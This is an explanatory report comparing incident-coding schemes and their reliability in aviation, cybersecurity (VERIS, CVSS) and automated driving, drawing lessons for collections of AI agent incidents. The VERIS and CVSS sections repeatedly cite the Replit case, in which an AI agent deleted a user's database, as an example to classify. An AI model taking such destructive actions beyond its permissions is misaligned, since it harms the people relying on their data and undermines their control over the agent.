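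O'Connor also measured how far the aviators agreed with each other on each code. The measure compares the variance of their answers with the variance that random answers would have:

r = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answers).

For a yes-or-no code, random answers have a variance of 0.25. If a share p of the coders choose the code, the observed variance is about p(1 − p), so

r ≈ 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

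An even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 1. O'Connor treated 0.6 as substantial agreement, which requires about 89% of coders to give the same answer. Across the two accidents, 17 codes were each chosen by at least half of the coders, and none of them reached 0.6. Agreement was much better on the codes that most coders rejected, but many of those were easy to rule out. A coder can dismiss 35 codes at once if weather, equipment and medical problems clearly played no part. An average over all 147 codes would therefore look reassuring but be a poor measure of agreement on the codes that most coders chose.

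O'Connor attributes the disagreement partly to overlapping definitions. For example, "complacency" includes reduced attention due to "an attitude of overconfidence", but "overconfidence" is also a separate code. He recommends cutting the number of codes by at least a third. The test was also hard because the aviators had only two hours of practical training in the system and each worked alone, whereas real Navy investigations have a board of at least five people.

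Coders agree more under more favourable conditions. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 people who had just finished a two-day course to use the standard version to classify 95 short descriptions of causes, taken from real accident reports in several industries. Her main measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but can handle any number of coders. Values of 0.80 and above count as reliable, and values from 0.67 up to 0.80 as tentatively reliable. Alpha was 0.79 for the four levels and 0.67 for the 19 categories.

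Agreement was much lower in a small military air traffic control organisation, which Olsen's *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) examined. Four controllers and three human-factors specialists taught themselves the system from a workbook. Ergai's comparison of the studies gives these figures, which are not corrected for chance:

| Coders | Same level | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| Ergai's 125 course participants | 84.8% | 68.7% |
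| Olsen's controllers | 64.8% | 36.1% |
| Olsen's human-factors specialists | 56.4% | 34.5% |

Training probably explains part of the gap. Ergai's participants also had an easier task than most investigators, because they didn't have to find the causes in a report before classifying them. Earlier research she cites puts agreement about 10% lower when coders work from actual reports. In another study in her comparison, 11 coders used an Australian military version of HFACS to classify full reports and agreed on only 39.9% of categories.

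Agreement fell in both Ergai's and Olsen's studies as the categories became finer. Some of the drop in raw percentage agreement is arithmetic, because two coders who choose the same category have also chosen the same level, but they can choose the same level and still differ on the category. However, alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell.

The number of categories is only part of the explanation, however. The preconditions level has seven categories, and alpha was at least 0.63 for all of them. The supervision level has only four, yet three of them were among the five worst in the study, with values between 0.49 and 0.53. The fourth, "failure to correct a known problem", scored 0.82. It describes a fairly specific failure, whereas "inadequate supervision" and "planned inappropriate operations" are hard to tell apart.

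The lowest value, 0.46, was for decision errors. In one of Ergai's descriptions, a forklift driver underestimated a container's weight and the forklift tipped over. About 73% of coders called this a perceptual error, 20% a decision error and 7% a skill-based error. Coders can't tell from the description whether the driver misjudged the container by eye or made a bad plan, and training can't supply that fact. Public accounts of AI agents probably have similar gaps, because they often describe what an agent did without the logs that would show why.

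Coders agreed more with their own earlier answers than with each other. When 59 of the participants repeated the exercise two weeks later, alpha between their first and second answers was 0.77 for the categories. A collection coded by one person may therefore be more consistent over time than one coded by many, but it will also repeat that person's habits, and its figures may jump when that person leaves.

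The most favourable overview, *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015), covers 14 papers. Most reported acceptable agreement, and results were better with more training and fewer changes to the original framework. Wiegmann and Shappell were assessing their own system, but the pattern fits the other evidence. When Li and Harris studied accident reports, two coders with ten hours of training reached kappas between 0.44 and 0.83, depending on the category.

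HFACS can thus work well for trained coders who use its broad levels, but much less well for people who learn it from a manual and try to use all of its detail. Many public AI incident collections rely on volunteers or language models, so the less favourable studies may better indicate how consistently those collections would be coded. Causal schemes for agent incidents that are based on human-factors methods need their own tests of agreement between coders, using the coders and sources they will have in practice.

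### What voluntary reports can and can't show

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA has no power to punish anyone in aviation, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. Staff remove all identifying details from reports, and a person who reports within ten days can receive limited immunity from penalties. The system excludes accidents and crimes, so most reports concern near misses and hazards.

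The FAA warns that people generally should not use these reports to determine distributions or trends. Some potential reporters have never heard of the system, and different parts of the industry have different reasons to use it. People are less likely to report events that seem minor. The offer of immunity may also attract reports from people who think they have broken a rule, though the FAA believes this motive is becoming less common.

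NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* estimates up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines forward from their own reporting programmes. If a large airline began or stopped forwarding its reports, the total could change sharply without any change in safety.

The reports can also be inaccurate, because NASA does not verify them and even experienced pilots misremember. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. A severity field based on reporters' impressions will contain the same kind of error.

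NASA also surveyed pilots directly through the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. A survey doesn't depend on people deciding to file a report, so it could in principle have produced rates. But the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that the questionnaires irreversibly combined very different parts of the industry. Some questions defined events vaguely, and others asked for information that pilots would not have had without an analysis after the flight. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported that these data should not be used to measure rates or trends either. Exposure data for AI agents would have the same problem if the definition of a failure were unclear.

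Voluntary reports are much better at revealing that a hazard exists. One credible account of a confusing chart or a badly placed switch can be enough to justify a check, however rare the problem is. When ASRS analysts find such a hazard, they alert the people or agencies who can correct it. NASA also publishes the reporters' narratives alongside the analysts' codes. In May 2026, NASA began using the *ASRS Database Online* site to ask people who process its exports automatically how a planned change to the database structure would affect them. Maintainers of AI incident collections could easily ask their own users the same question before a revision.

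Two events in 1974, before ASRS existed, show why airlines need to share incident reports. A United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood its approach clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed high ground. The crew reported the event and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA later changed the rules on approach clearances, and the crash helped persuade it to create a reporting system that the whole industry could share.

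## Cybersecurity: breach records and severity scores

Cybersecurity has one schema, VERIS, for recording breaches and a separate system, CVSS, for scoring software flaws that attackers could exploit. VERIS records who did what to which asset and with what effect. Verizon, which maintains it, replaced its incident categories in 2021 and could still sort older breaches into the new ones. CVSS had a yes-or-no field for whether damage could spread beyond the flawed component. Practitioners split between the two answers in roughly the same proportion whatever the flaw, and the 2023 version dropped the field.

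### Recording a breach in VERIS

Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes a yearly report on data breaches that draws on records from many organisations. It developed VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, in 2010 to analyse these records in one format, as Verizon's *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe* explains. According to the VERIS documentation, earlier attempts to pool such data struggled partly because the field had no commonly accepted taxonomy.

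A VERIS record has four main parts: the actor who caused or contributed to the incident, the action, the asset, and the affected attribute of the asset (confidentiality, integrity or availability). VERIS's *Threat Actions* lists seven categories of action: malware, hacking, social (which includes deceiving people), misuse, physical, error and environmental. Most incidents involve more than one action.

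VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* shows how to code a lost laptop. The table lists that example alongside an invented breach in which an employee shares a password against company policy and a criminal uses it to copy customer records.

| Field | Lost laptop | Copied customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Internal: end-user | External: criminal. Internal: employee |
| Motive | Not applicable | Criminal: money. Employee: unknown |
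| Action | Error: loss through carelessness | Hacking with the shared password; misuse |
| Asset | Laptop | Database |
| Attribute | Confidentiality, availability | Confidentiality |
| Data disclosed | No | Yes |

The laptop case has no attacker, but coders need no special rule for it because error is another category of action. The timeline field for the first malicious action doesn't apply. In the second case, the employee counts as an actor alongside the criminal because VERIS includes insiders whose inappropriate behaviour made the breach easier. Analysts can usually tell from the action whether there was an adversary, since hacking implies an attacker and error doesn't. For misuse, they also need the motive, because an employee may break a rule to steal data or just to save time.

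The laptop record lists confidentiality, even though the laptop was encrypted and no data got out, because that attribute in VERIS also covers loss of possession. Counting every "confidentiality" record as a leak would therefore overcount leaks, which the separate disclosure field prevents.

Nearly every required field in VERIS accepts "unknown". The simplest valid record in the VERIS guide for beginners lists a confirmed security incident in 2017, with the actor, action, asset, attribute and discovery method all "unknown". It also includes the schema version, so a later analyst can tell which rules applied. An organisation that knows very little can still contribute a record, although analysts can do little with it except count it.

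An attacker might infect one company with malware, steal a password there and use it to log in to a second company. Verizon's *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us* explains that the company's researchers create two linked records for such a case, because the first victim needs better protection against malware and the second needs stronger logins. Separate records help with prevention, but they raise the total number of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* treats one continuous episode as one incident, so it would probably count the same events once.

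AI agents don't fit neatly into these fields. VERIS divides actors into outsiders, insiders and business partners. A coder could record the Replit deletion as an error by a partner, or treat the agent as an insider or as one of the victim's assets. Each choice would put the same event in a different group, so a codebook for agent incidents needs a rule for which one to use.

Translating records into other schemes also loses some of them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS methodology* maps VERIS to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, but covers only part of VERIS because some values have no clear equivalent in ATT&CK. For example, a lost laptop involves no attacker's technique.

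### Regrouping old breaches

In its 2014 report, Verizon clustered incidents with similar VERIS values into nine patterns, including point-of-sale intrusions (attacks on shops' payment systems), crimeware, cyber-espionage and miscellaneous errors. Verizon's new clustering in 2021 dropped several of these patterns and added "system intrusion" and "social engineering".

The patterns are derived categories, so analysts could apply the new ones to old breaches. For example, the record of a 2013 breach in which criminals hacked a shop's network and put malware on its payment terminals would list an external actor, hacking and malware as actions, and a payment terminal as the asset. The 2014 scheme would classify this as a point-of-sale intrusion because of the asset, while the 2021 scheme would normally classify it as a system intrusion because it combines hacking and malware. Analysts can reclassify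 the breach from these fields without finding and rereading the original account, whereas American statisticians had to go back to the wording of death certificates.

Regrouping works only for distinctions the fields already record. VERIS does not yet capture the order of events, though its developers have considered adding this in a version 2.0. A record can show that a breach involved both deception and malware without showing which came first, so existing records could not be sorted into a future pattern based on that order. Version 1.3.2 also added and changed some permitted values, which older records will lack unless someone recodes those records.

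Better categories can't fix a biased collection. Verizon doesn't claim that its findings represent all breaches in all organisations. It acknowledges bias but believes the combined records are closer to reality than any single contributor's. Its free public dataset, the VERIS Community Database (VCDB), has a narrower base. Verizon's *Error detecting data visualizations* (2017) describes how staff gather breaches from the news and from reports to attorneys general, then code them through a web application. VCDB contributors may record only public information that appears in the cited links.

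This last rule lets anyone check a record against its sources, but many fields that the investigators could have filled stay unknown. The dataset's contents depend on which breaches companies have to disclose and which ones journalists cover. Public collections of AI incidents rely on similar sources and probably have similar gaps.

### The Scope field in CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2004, rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Companies use it to decide which flaws to fix first. According to the *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, merchants who process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. The score measures the harm an attacker could do with a flaw and doesn't record any harm actually done.

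In CVSS version 3.1, an analyst fills in eight fields. Four describe how an attack works, such as whether it needs a login, and three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, Scope, is "changed" if the flaw lets an attacker affect resources under a different security authority, which is something that grants and manages access, such as an operating system. Scope is changed if an attacker breaks out of a virtual machine and deletes files on the host computer, but usually not if a malicious PDF compromises other files on the same operating system.

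Scope also altered the arithmetic. CVE-2013-0375 is a flaw in the database software MySQL that any logged-in user could exploit over a network, with low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability. (A CVE is an entry in the public list of known flaws.) A low impact has a weight of 0.22, so the combined impact is

1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.3916.

The table shows the rest of the calculation, leaving out one term that is negligible here.

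| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.3916 = 2.51 | 7.52 × (0.3916 − 0.029) = 2.73 |
| Ease of attack | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.08 |
| Score, rounded up | 5.4 | 6.4 |

FIRST counts this as a changed Scope, so the official score is 6.4. An analyst who disagreed only about Scope would have scored the flaw one point lower.

Analysts found the Scope field difficult from early on. An earlier experiment on scoring accuracy left it out because even the system's designers debated how to set it. Version 3.1 rewrote the definition to make it clearer, and the guide added a list of examples.

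### How consistently practitioners score

Rewriting the definition did not produce agreement among scorers. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score flaws under version 3.1, giving each person four short descriptions. The survey ran in the winter of 2020–21, more than a year after the new definition came out.

The researchers tested Scope on five flaws. The correct answer was "changed" for two of them, both cases of cross-site scripting (where a website runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser), and "unchanged" for the other three. For every flaw, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". The majority was therefore wrong about both cross-site scripting flaws, and participants' answers barely depended on which flaw they were rating.

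The study measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which works like O'Connor's measure for naval accidents. The coefficients for Scope ranged from 0.04 to 0.08, and a 60/40 split gives about 0.04.

The disagreement could change how urgently a company responds. One of the five, a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, has an official score of 8.8, which is "high". Changing only its Scope raises the score to 9.6, which is "critical".

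Participants did somewhat better on other fields. For reflected cross-site scripting, in which the victim has to click a malicious link, 76% of participants correctly said the attack required a user's involvement. For stored cross-site scripting, in which the victim only has to visit an infected page, 58% got this right. FIRST counted a visit as involvement in its examples, but many participants apparently didn't know this.

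The choice of statistic also affects how much agreement is reported. For a flaw that let attackers intercept a banking app's traffic, about 60% of raters said the attack could come from any network and nearly 30% said only from a nearby one. Finn's coefficient was 0.75, much higher than for fields with a similar split, because it treated those two answers as adjacent on a scale. Anyone reporting agreement on an ordered field such as autonomy level should therefore state how far the statistic counts close answers as agreement.

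Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored the first time. Of these 59, 68% gave at least one flaw a different severity rating on the scale from "none" to "critical".

| Flaw | People | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
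| Missing protection on a cookie | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| All repeated ratings | 118 | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Of the individual ratings, 43% changed. They moved up about as often as down, so the scorers don't seem to have become stricter or more lenient. More likely, many of the original answers were close to guesses. Having one person code a whole collection would not remove this inconsistency.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people gave the correct answer. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read them. When asked what the availability field refers to, 74 of 196 people gave the documented answer, that it concerns the operation of the service, while 112 thought it also included the data.

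VERIS and CVSS use "availability" differently. Under CVSS, an attacker who deletes a website's files damages integrity, because the service still runs. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview*, a guide to VERIS, lists deletion as a loss of availability. The Replit deletion would therefore count as a loss of availability under VERIS but mainly as a loss of integrity under CVSS, and a crosswalk that matched fields by name would misclassify it.

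The study probably understates how consistent scoring is in practice. Wunder and colleagues chose fields and flaws that experts had already described as problematic. Participants worked alone from brief descriptions, whereas an assessment at work involves about ten people on average. Still, the difficult cases were also common ones, since five of the flaws belonged to the three most dangerous types on a widely used 2022 list.

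### Separate impacts in version 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), released in November, dropped Scope. Analysts now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems affected. Each of the six ratings is none, low or high. Analysts no longer have to decide separately whether a boundary counts, though they still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends.

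FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) scores the MySQL flaw again:

| | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | No such field |
| Impact on the vulnerable system | No separate rating | None |
| Impact on other systems | Low confidentiality, low integrity | Low confidentiality, low integrity |
| Score | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Severity | Medium | Medium |

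The flaw hasn't changed, so a chart that joined the two versions would show an improvement that never happened.

No simple rule can convert every CVSS 3.1 score to version 4.0. When Scope was changed, version 3.1 recorded only the impact on the more severely affected component, so analysts can't recover the impact on the other one from the score. The two versions also draw system boundaries differently. If a program breaks through a processor's internal privilege levels, version 3.1 counts that as a changed Scope, but version 4.0 counts it as an impact on the vulnerable system because it treats the whole processor as one system. A changed Scope therefore doesn't always translate into an impact on subsequent systems.

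The earlier move from version 3.0 to 3.1 was much easier to measure. It adjusted some formulas, and FIRST could run the old and new ones on every possible combination of field values. For the environmental score, which adapts the rating to a particular organisation, fewer than 7% of combinations rose by 0.1, fewer than 1% fell by 0.1, and none changed by more. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the field values behind it, and stored values allow this kind of check as long as the fields keep their meaning.

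For version 4.0, FIRST built a new scoring method instead of adjusting the formula. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270 groups and repeatedly asked experts which of two groups was more severe. It turned their answers into a ranking with the Elo method, which is also used to rank chess players. Five members of the working group then marked where "low", "medium", "high" and "critical" should begin in the ranking, and FIRST averaged their choices. It kept the old numerical bands, so "high" still starts at 7.0, but individual scores can still change between versions, as the MySQL flaw shows.

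The CVSS ratings for subsequent systems are the nearest precedent for a blast radius field. They record how badly an attack could affect other systems but not how many it could reach, and FIRST places the number of affected customers outside CVSS. An incident record would need both severity and reach, along with the effects that actually occurred. In the Replit case, the rating would also depend on what the person classifying the incident counted as the vulnerable system. FIRST treats a database that serves only one product as part of that product, so the damage stayed inside the vulnerable system if that system was Lemkin's app, but spread to a separate system if it was the agent.

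Wunder and colleagues tested only version 3.1, so their results can't show whether analysts agree more under the new fields. The open-source wiki project XWiki was still unsure how to score attacks that reach the host server. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor points out that some XWiki users already have permission to run anything on that server, so such an attack crosses a boundary for other users but arguably not for them. FIRST's own guide describes a leaked password as a loss of confidentiality only, but mistakenly lists values that record a loss of availability instead.

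CVSS version 4.0 settled a dispute over how to score a page visit by replacing the yes-or-no answer on user interaction with three values, none, passive and active. Most stored cross-site scripting now falls under "passive" and the reflected kind under "active".

FIRST also retired the Report Confidence field, noting that its value was usually "confirmed". A field with the same value in nearly every record does little to help people tell records apart. Confidence will probably vary more among agent incidents, where the evidence ranges from a company's own investigation to a single social media post, but maintainers should check that coders use the whole scale.

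CVSS treats missing information as the worst case. If nobody knows whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, version 4.0 calculates the score as if they were. This is a cautious default for deciding what to fix, but it would distort a count of exploited flaws. FIRST therefore adds letters to each score's name to show which groups of fields the analyst used. "CVSS-B", for example, means the score ignores information about actual threats or the user's own systems.

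### The 2026 surge and the National Vulnerability Database

Many people get these scores from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST used to aim to "enrich" every CVE with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, but it could not keep up. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still had a backlog from early 2024.

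On 15 April 2026, NIST began prioritizing which entries in its vulnerability database to enrich. According to SecurityWeek (2026), it now focuses on flaws that the government's cybersecurity agency lists as known to be exploited, and on flaws in software that federal agencies use or that an executive order defines as critical. All other new entries still appear in the database, but NIST schedules them for enrichment only if a user asks and it has the resources. It also set aside most of the backlog.

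*Two Months In* (2026) examined the entries published between 15 April and 15 June:

| | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 13,441 | 100% |
| Not scheduled for enrichment | 5,099 | 38% |
| Selected but not yet analysed | 1,583 | 12% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |

The number of published entries continues as before, so analysts can still chart how many flaws people report. Trends based on NIST's added details have a break in April 2026. The missing half is also far from a random sample, since NIST chooses entries for their importance. An invented example shows the effect on severity:

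| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Critical flaws | 100 | 100 |
| Flaws NIST scores | 1,000 | 500 |
| Critical flaws among those | 100 | 75 |
| Critical share | 10% | 15% |

The count of critical flaws falls by a quarter while their share rises by half, even though the flaws themselves are the same. An analyst could mistakenly report either change as a trend. A collection that can't fully code every record could avoid this by coding a small random sample of the rest and using it to estimate figures for the whole collection.

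Older entries also have gaps. NVD's *CVE-2013-1548*, the entry for another MySQL flaw, shows a NIST score under version 2 but none under version 3 or 4. A severity trend going back to 2013 would have to combine versions or leave out flaws like this one.

NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already provided one. This avoids duplicated work, but the second score served as a check on the first. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 05/13/2025* (2025) compares one submitter's values with NIST's. For CVE-2025-2031, the submitter entered an unchanged Scope, no user interaction and a low impact on confidentiality, while NIST entered a changed Scope, required user interaction and a high impact on confidentiality. A reader who saw only the submitter's values would not have known that another careful scorer could disagree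 on three fields.

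## Driving automation: autonomy levels and crash reports

Carmakers have had a common scale of autonomy since 2014, but a car's level on that scale doesn't show who was driving when it crashed. Since 2021 the US regulator has made companies report certain crashes if the automation was on shortly before impact. In 2025 it stopped collecting reports of many minor crashes, so counts from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure, but Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

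### The six levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued J3016 in January 2014. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the system and a person share the work of driving. The table follows the definitions in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, with Level 0 added.

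| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who takes over in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person; the system helps with steering or speed, not both | Person | Person |
| 2 | System steers and controls speed in some conditions | Person | Person |
| 3 | System, in some conditions | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in some conditions | System | System |
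| 5 | System, in all conditions | System | System |

A driver using a Level 2 system must watch the road constantly, even while the car steers itself. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system. Level 3 still needs a person ready to take over, whereas a Level 4 car can travel with only passengers or with nobody inside. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, places Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and notes that no Level 5 vehicle exists yet.

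SAE has revised J3016 three times and kept the six levels each time. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) explains that safety systems that step in only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking, don't count as driving automation because they leave the driver's role unchanged. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021) reports that SAE issued another edition in June 2018 and replaced it in April 2021.

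The 2021 revision clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4. According to Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation*, it allows for Level 3 systems that deal with some failures themselves and Level 4 systems that sometimes alert the people in the car. It also separated remote assistance, in which a person advises the car from a distance, from remote driving, in which a person controls it. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interviewee who worked on the standard calls it "a convention" that "could be other than it is". Keeping the same six numbers lets analysts compare old and new records, although a few borderline systems may have changed level.

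### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) began the crash series in June 2021 to find safety defects early. It applies only to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names (106 in 2026), not to car owners. The reports are compulsory, unlike the aviation reports that NASA collects, and a company that fails to file them can face civil penalties.

A company must report a crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash meets a threshold. The thresholds have differed for driver assistance and automated driving from the start. These have applied since June 2025:

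| What happened | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within five days |
| Damage over $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly |
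| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

NHTSA requires companies to report more kinds of crashes for automated driving than for driver assistance because an automated system does the whole driving task. The robotaxi total therefore includes minor crashes, such as scraped bumpers, that the driver assistance total leaves out, so comparing the two would make automated driving look worse than it is.

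### What the car was doing when it crashed

NHTSA counts a test car as having an automated driving system if its developer intends the finished version to drive itself, even if a safety driver was steering by hand when the car crashed. For the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions that companies had filed for crashes of Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. In 107 of 977 incidents (11%), the automation was not engaged in the time leading up to the crash. The researchers still counted a crash as automated if a safety driver took over only to avoid an imminent collision.

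The 30-second rule addresses the opposite problem, in which a system hands back control just before impact and so seems to have played no part. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) justifies the window on the grounds that a handover takes time and drivers may be confused about who is in control. It adds that changing the window could make it harder to compare trends with those from earlier versions of the order. The rule also covers failed attempts to switch the automation on.

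A report can therefore meet the rule without showing whether a person or the automation was driving at impact. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to record the exact level in use immediately before impact and to stop grouping Levels 3 to 5 under one value. NHTSA did not change the form, saying it could ask for the level in a follow-up investigation.

The difference between design and use also affects the charts on NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which used to sort crashes by the system a vehicle had on board and now sort them by the system engaged. Some companies had also labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving, or automated driving systems as Level 2, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this.

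Another field records who was operating the vehicle. In the data that Teoh and colleagues studied, all 372 crashes marked "none" came from Waymo, and all 112 that listed only a remote operator or assistant came from Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service. Waymo also uses remote assistance, so anyone comparing the two groups to see whether it matters would be comparing two companies instead.

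### How the 2025 amendment changed the series

Until June 2025, companies had to report every automated-driving crash that caused any property damage. An amendment then exempted crashes with damage of $1,000 or less in which another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA wanted to filter out collisions with stationary cars, because minor collisions were less likely to help its investigations. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* list other changes. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed, and they have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

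Usually only one company now has to report each crash, so the number of records can fall even if the number of crashes doesn't. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records from the earlier years described only 977 incidents. Some of the extra records were updates, which companies still file when they have new information.

Waymo (2025) reports that NHTSA also changed the form. It merged two airbag fields, split each grade of injury by whether the person needed hospital or emergency treatment, and dropped a question about police investigations. It also removed the address and zip code. The zip code returned in September 2025, leaving a gap of about three months for anyone mapping crashes.

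Teoh and colleagues' figures show how much a threshold can matter. The researchers excluded incidents that were not on public roads, were not really crashes or did not involve engaged automation, along with two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The last column includes the crashes they marked "maybe".

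| Year | All crashes in the sample | Worth reporting to the police |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, from July | 38 | 9 |
| 2022 | 112 | 22 |
| 2023 | 224 | 67 |
| 2024 | 362 | 61 |

Between 2023 and 2024, the full count rose by 62% while the count of more serious crashes fell by 9%. If NHTSA had switched from the first definition to the second at the start of 2024, crashes would have appeared to fall by 73%, from 224 to 61. Neither count shows whether the cars became safer, because mileage also changed and Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

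The real 2025 threshold is less strict than this police standard, but it depends on which vehicle did the striking. A light bump must be reported if the robotaxi hit a parked car, but need not be if another car hit the robotaxi. In the sample, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 68 of 736 crashes, or 9%. Leaving out all 528 minor crashes in which it was not the striking vehicle would raise that share to 33%, with no change in how the cars drove. The actual rule leaves out fewer crashes but also raises the share. Waymo stopped comparing its property-damage crashes with those of human drivers because no human data follows the same rule.

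Analysts can correct for a higher threshold by removing the older crashes that fall below it, but only if they know how much damage each crash caused. The old descriptions are often too vague for this. IIHS found that "minor damage" sometimes meant a scratched bumper and sometimes seemed to mean something like a broken rear windshield. It recommends coding the type of damage, which would let analysts apply a later threshold to earlier crashes. NHTSA keeps reports from before June 2025 in separate files, which makes it harder to combine them with later ones by accident.

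### Why manufacturers' totals mislead

Waymo accounts for 488 of the 736 crashes, Cruise for 141 and Zoox, another robotaxi company, for 53. NHTSA doesn't collect fleet sizes or miles driven under the order, and Zoox doesn't publish its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether Zoox crashes more or less often per mile than Waymo.

Manufacturers also differ in how much they know about crashes. Some cars use telematics to send the manufacturer detailed data almost immediately after a crash. Others send little, and since most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. NHTSA warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better data.

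Consumer Reports (2026) gives two examples involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted the company a month after that crash. Ford had telematics programmes but had not designed them to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that can monitor its vehicles to have a duty to identify crashes. NHTSA kept the existing rule, under which the duty begins once a company has received information about a crash from any source.

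Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. These fields are among the most useful for working out why a crash happened. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions, and some companies had blacked out the entire text.

Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* describes NHTSA's plan for a permanent rule that might require exposure data (fleet numbers and mileage). In 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage to the current order, which it describes as an early-warning system rather than a way to compare technologies, but it still plans a permanent rule.

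### Crashes per mile

Waymo has published its own analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. The analysis used the company's mileage data and the crash reports it had filed with NHTSA.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
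| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 3.77 × 271.3 = 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's own rate gives 0.67 × 271.3 = 182, which is 841 fewer.

The result depends on how Waymo estimated the human crash rate. The company used police-reported crashes and mileage from the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It did not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers doesn't include it. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't represent how a careful person drives.

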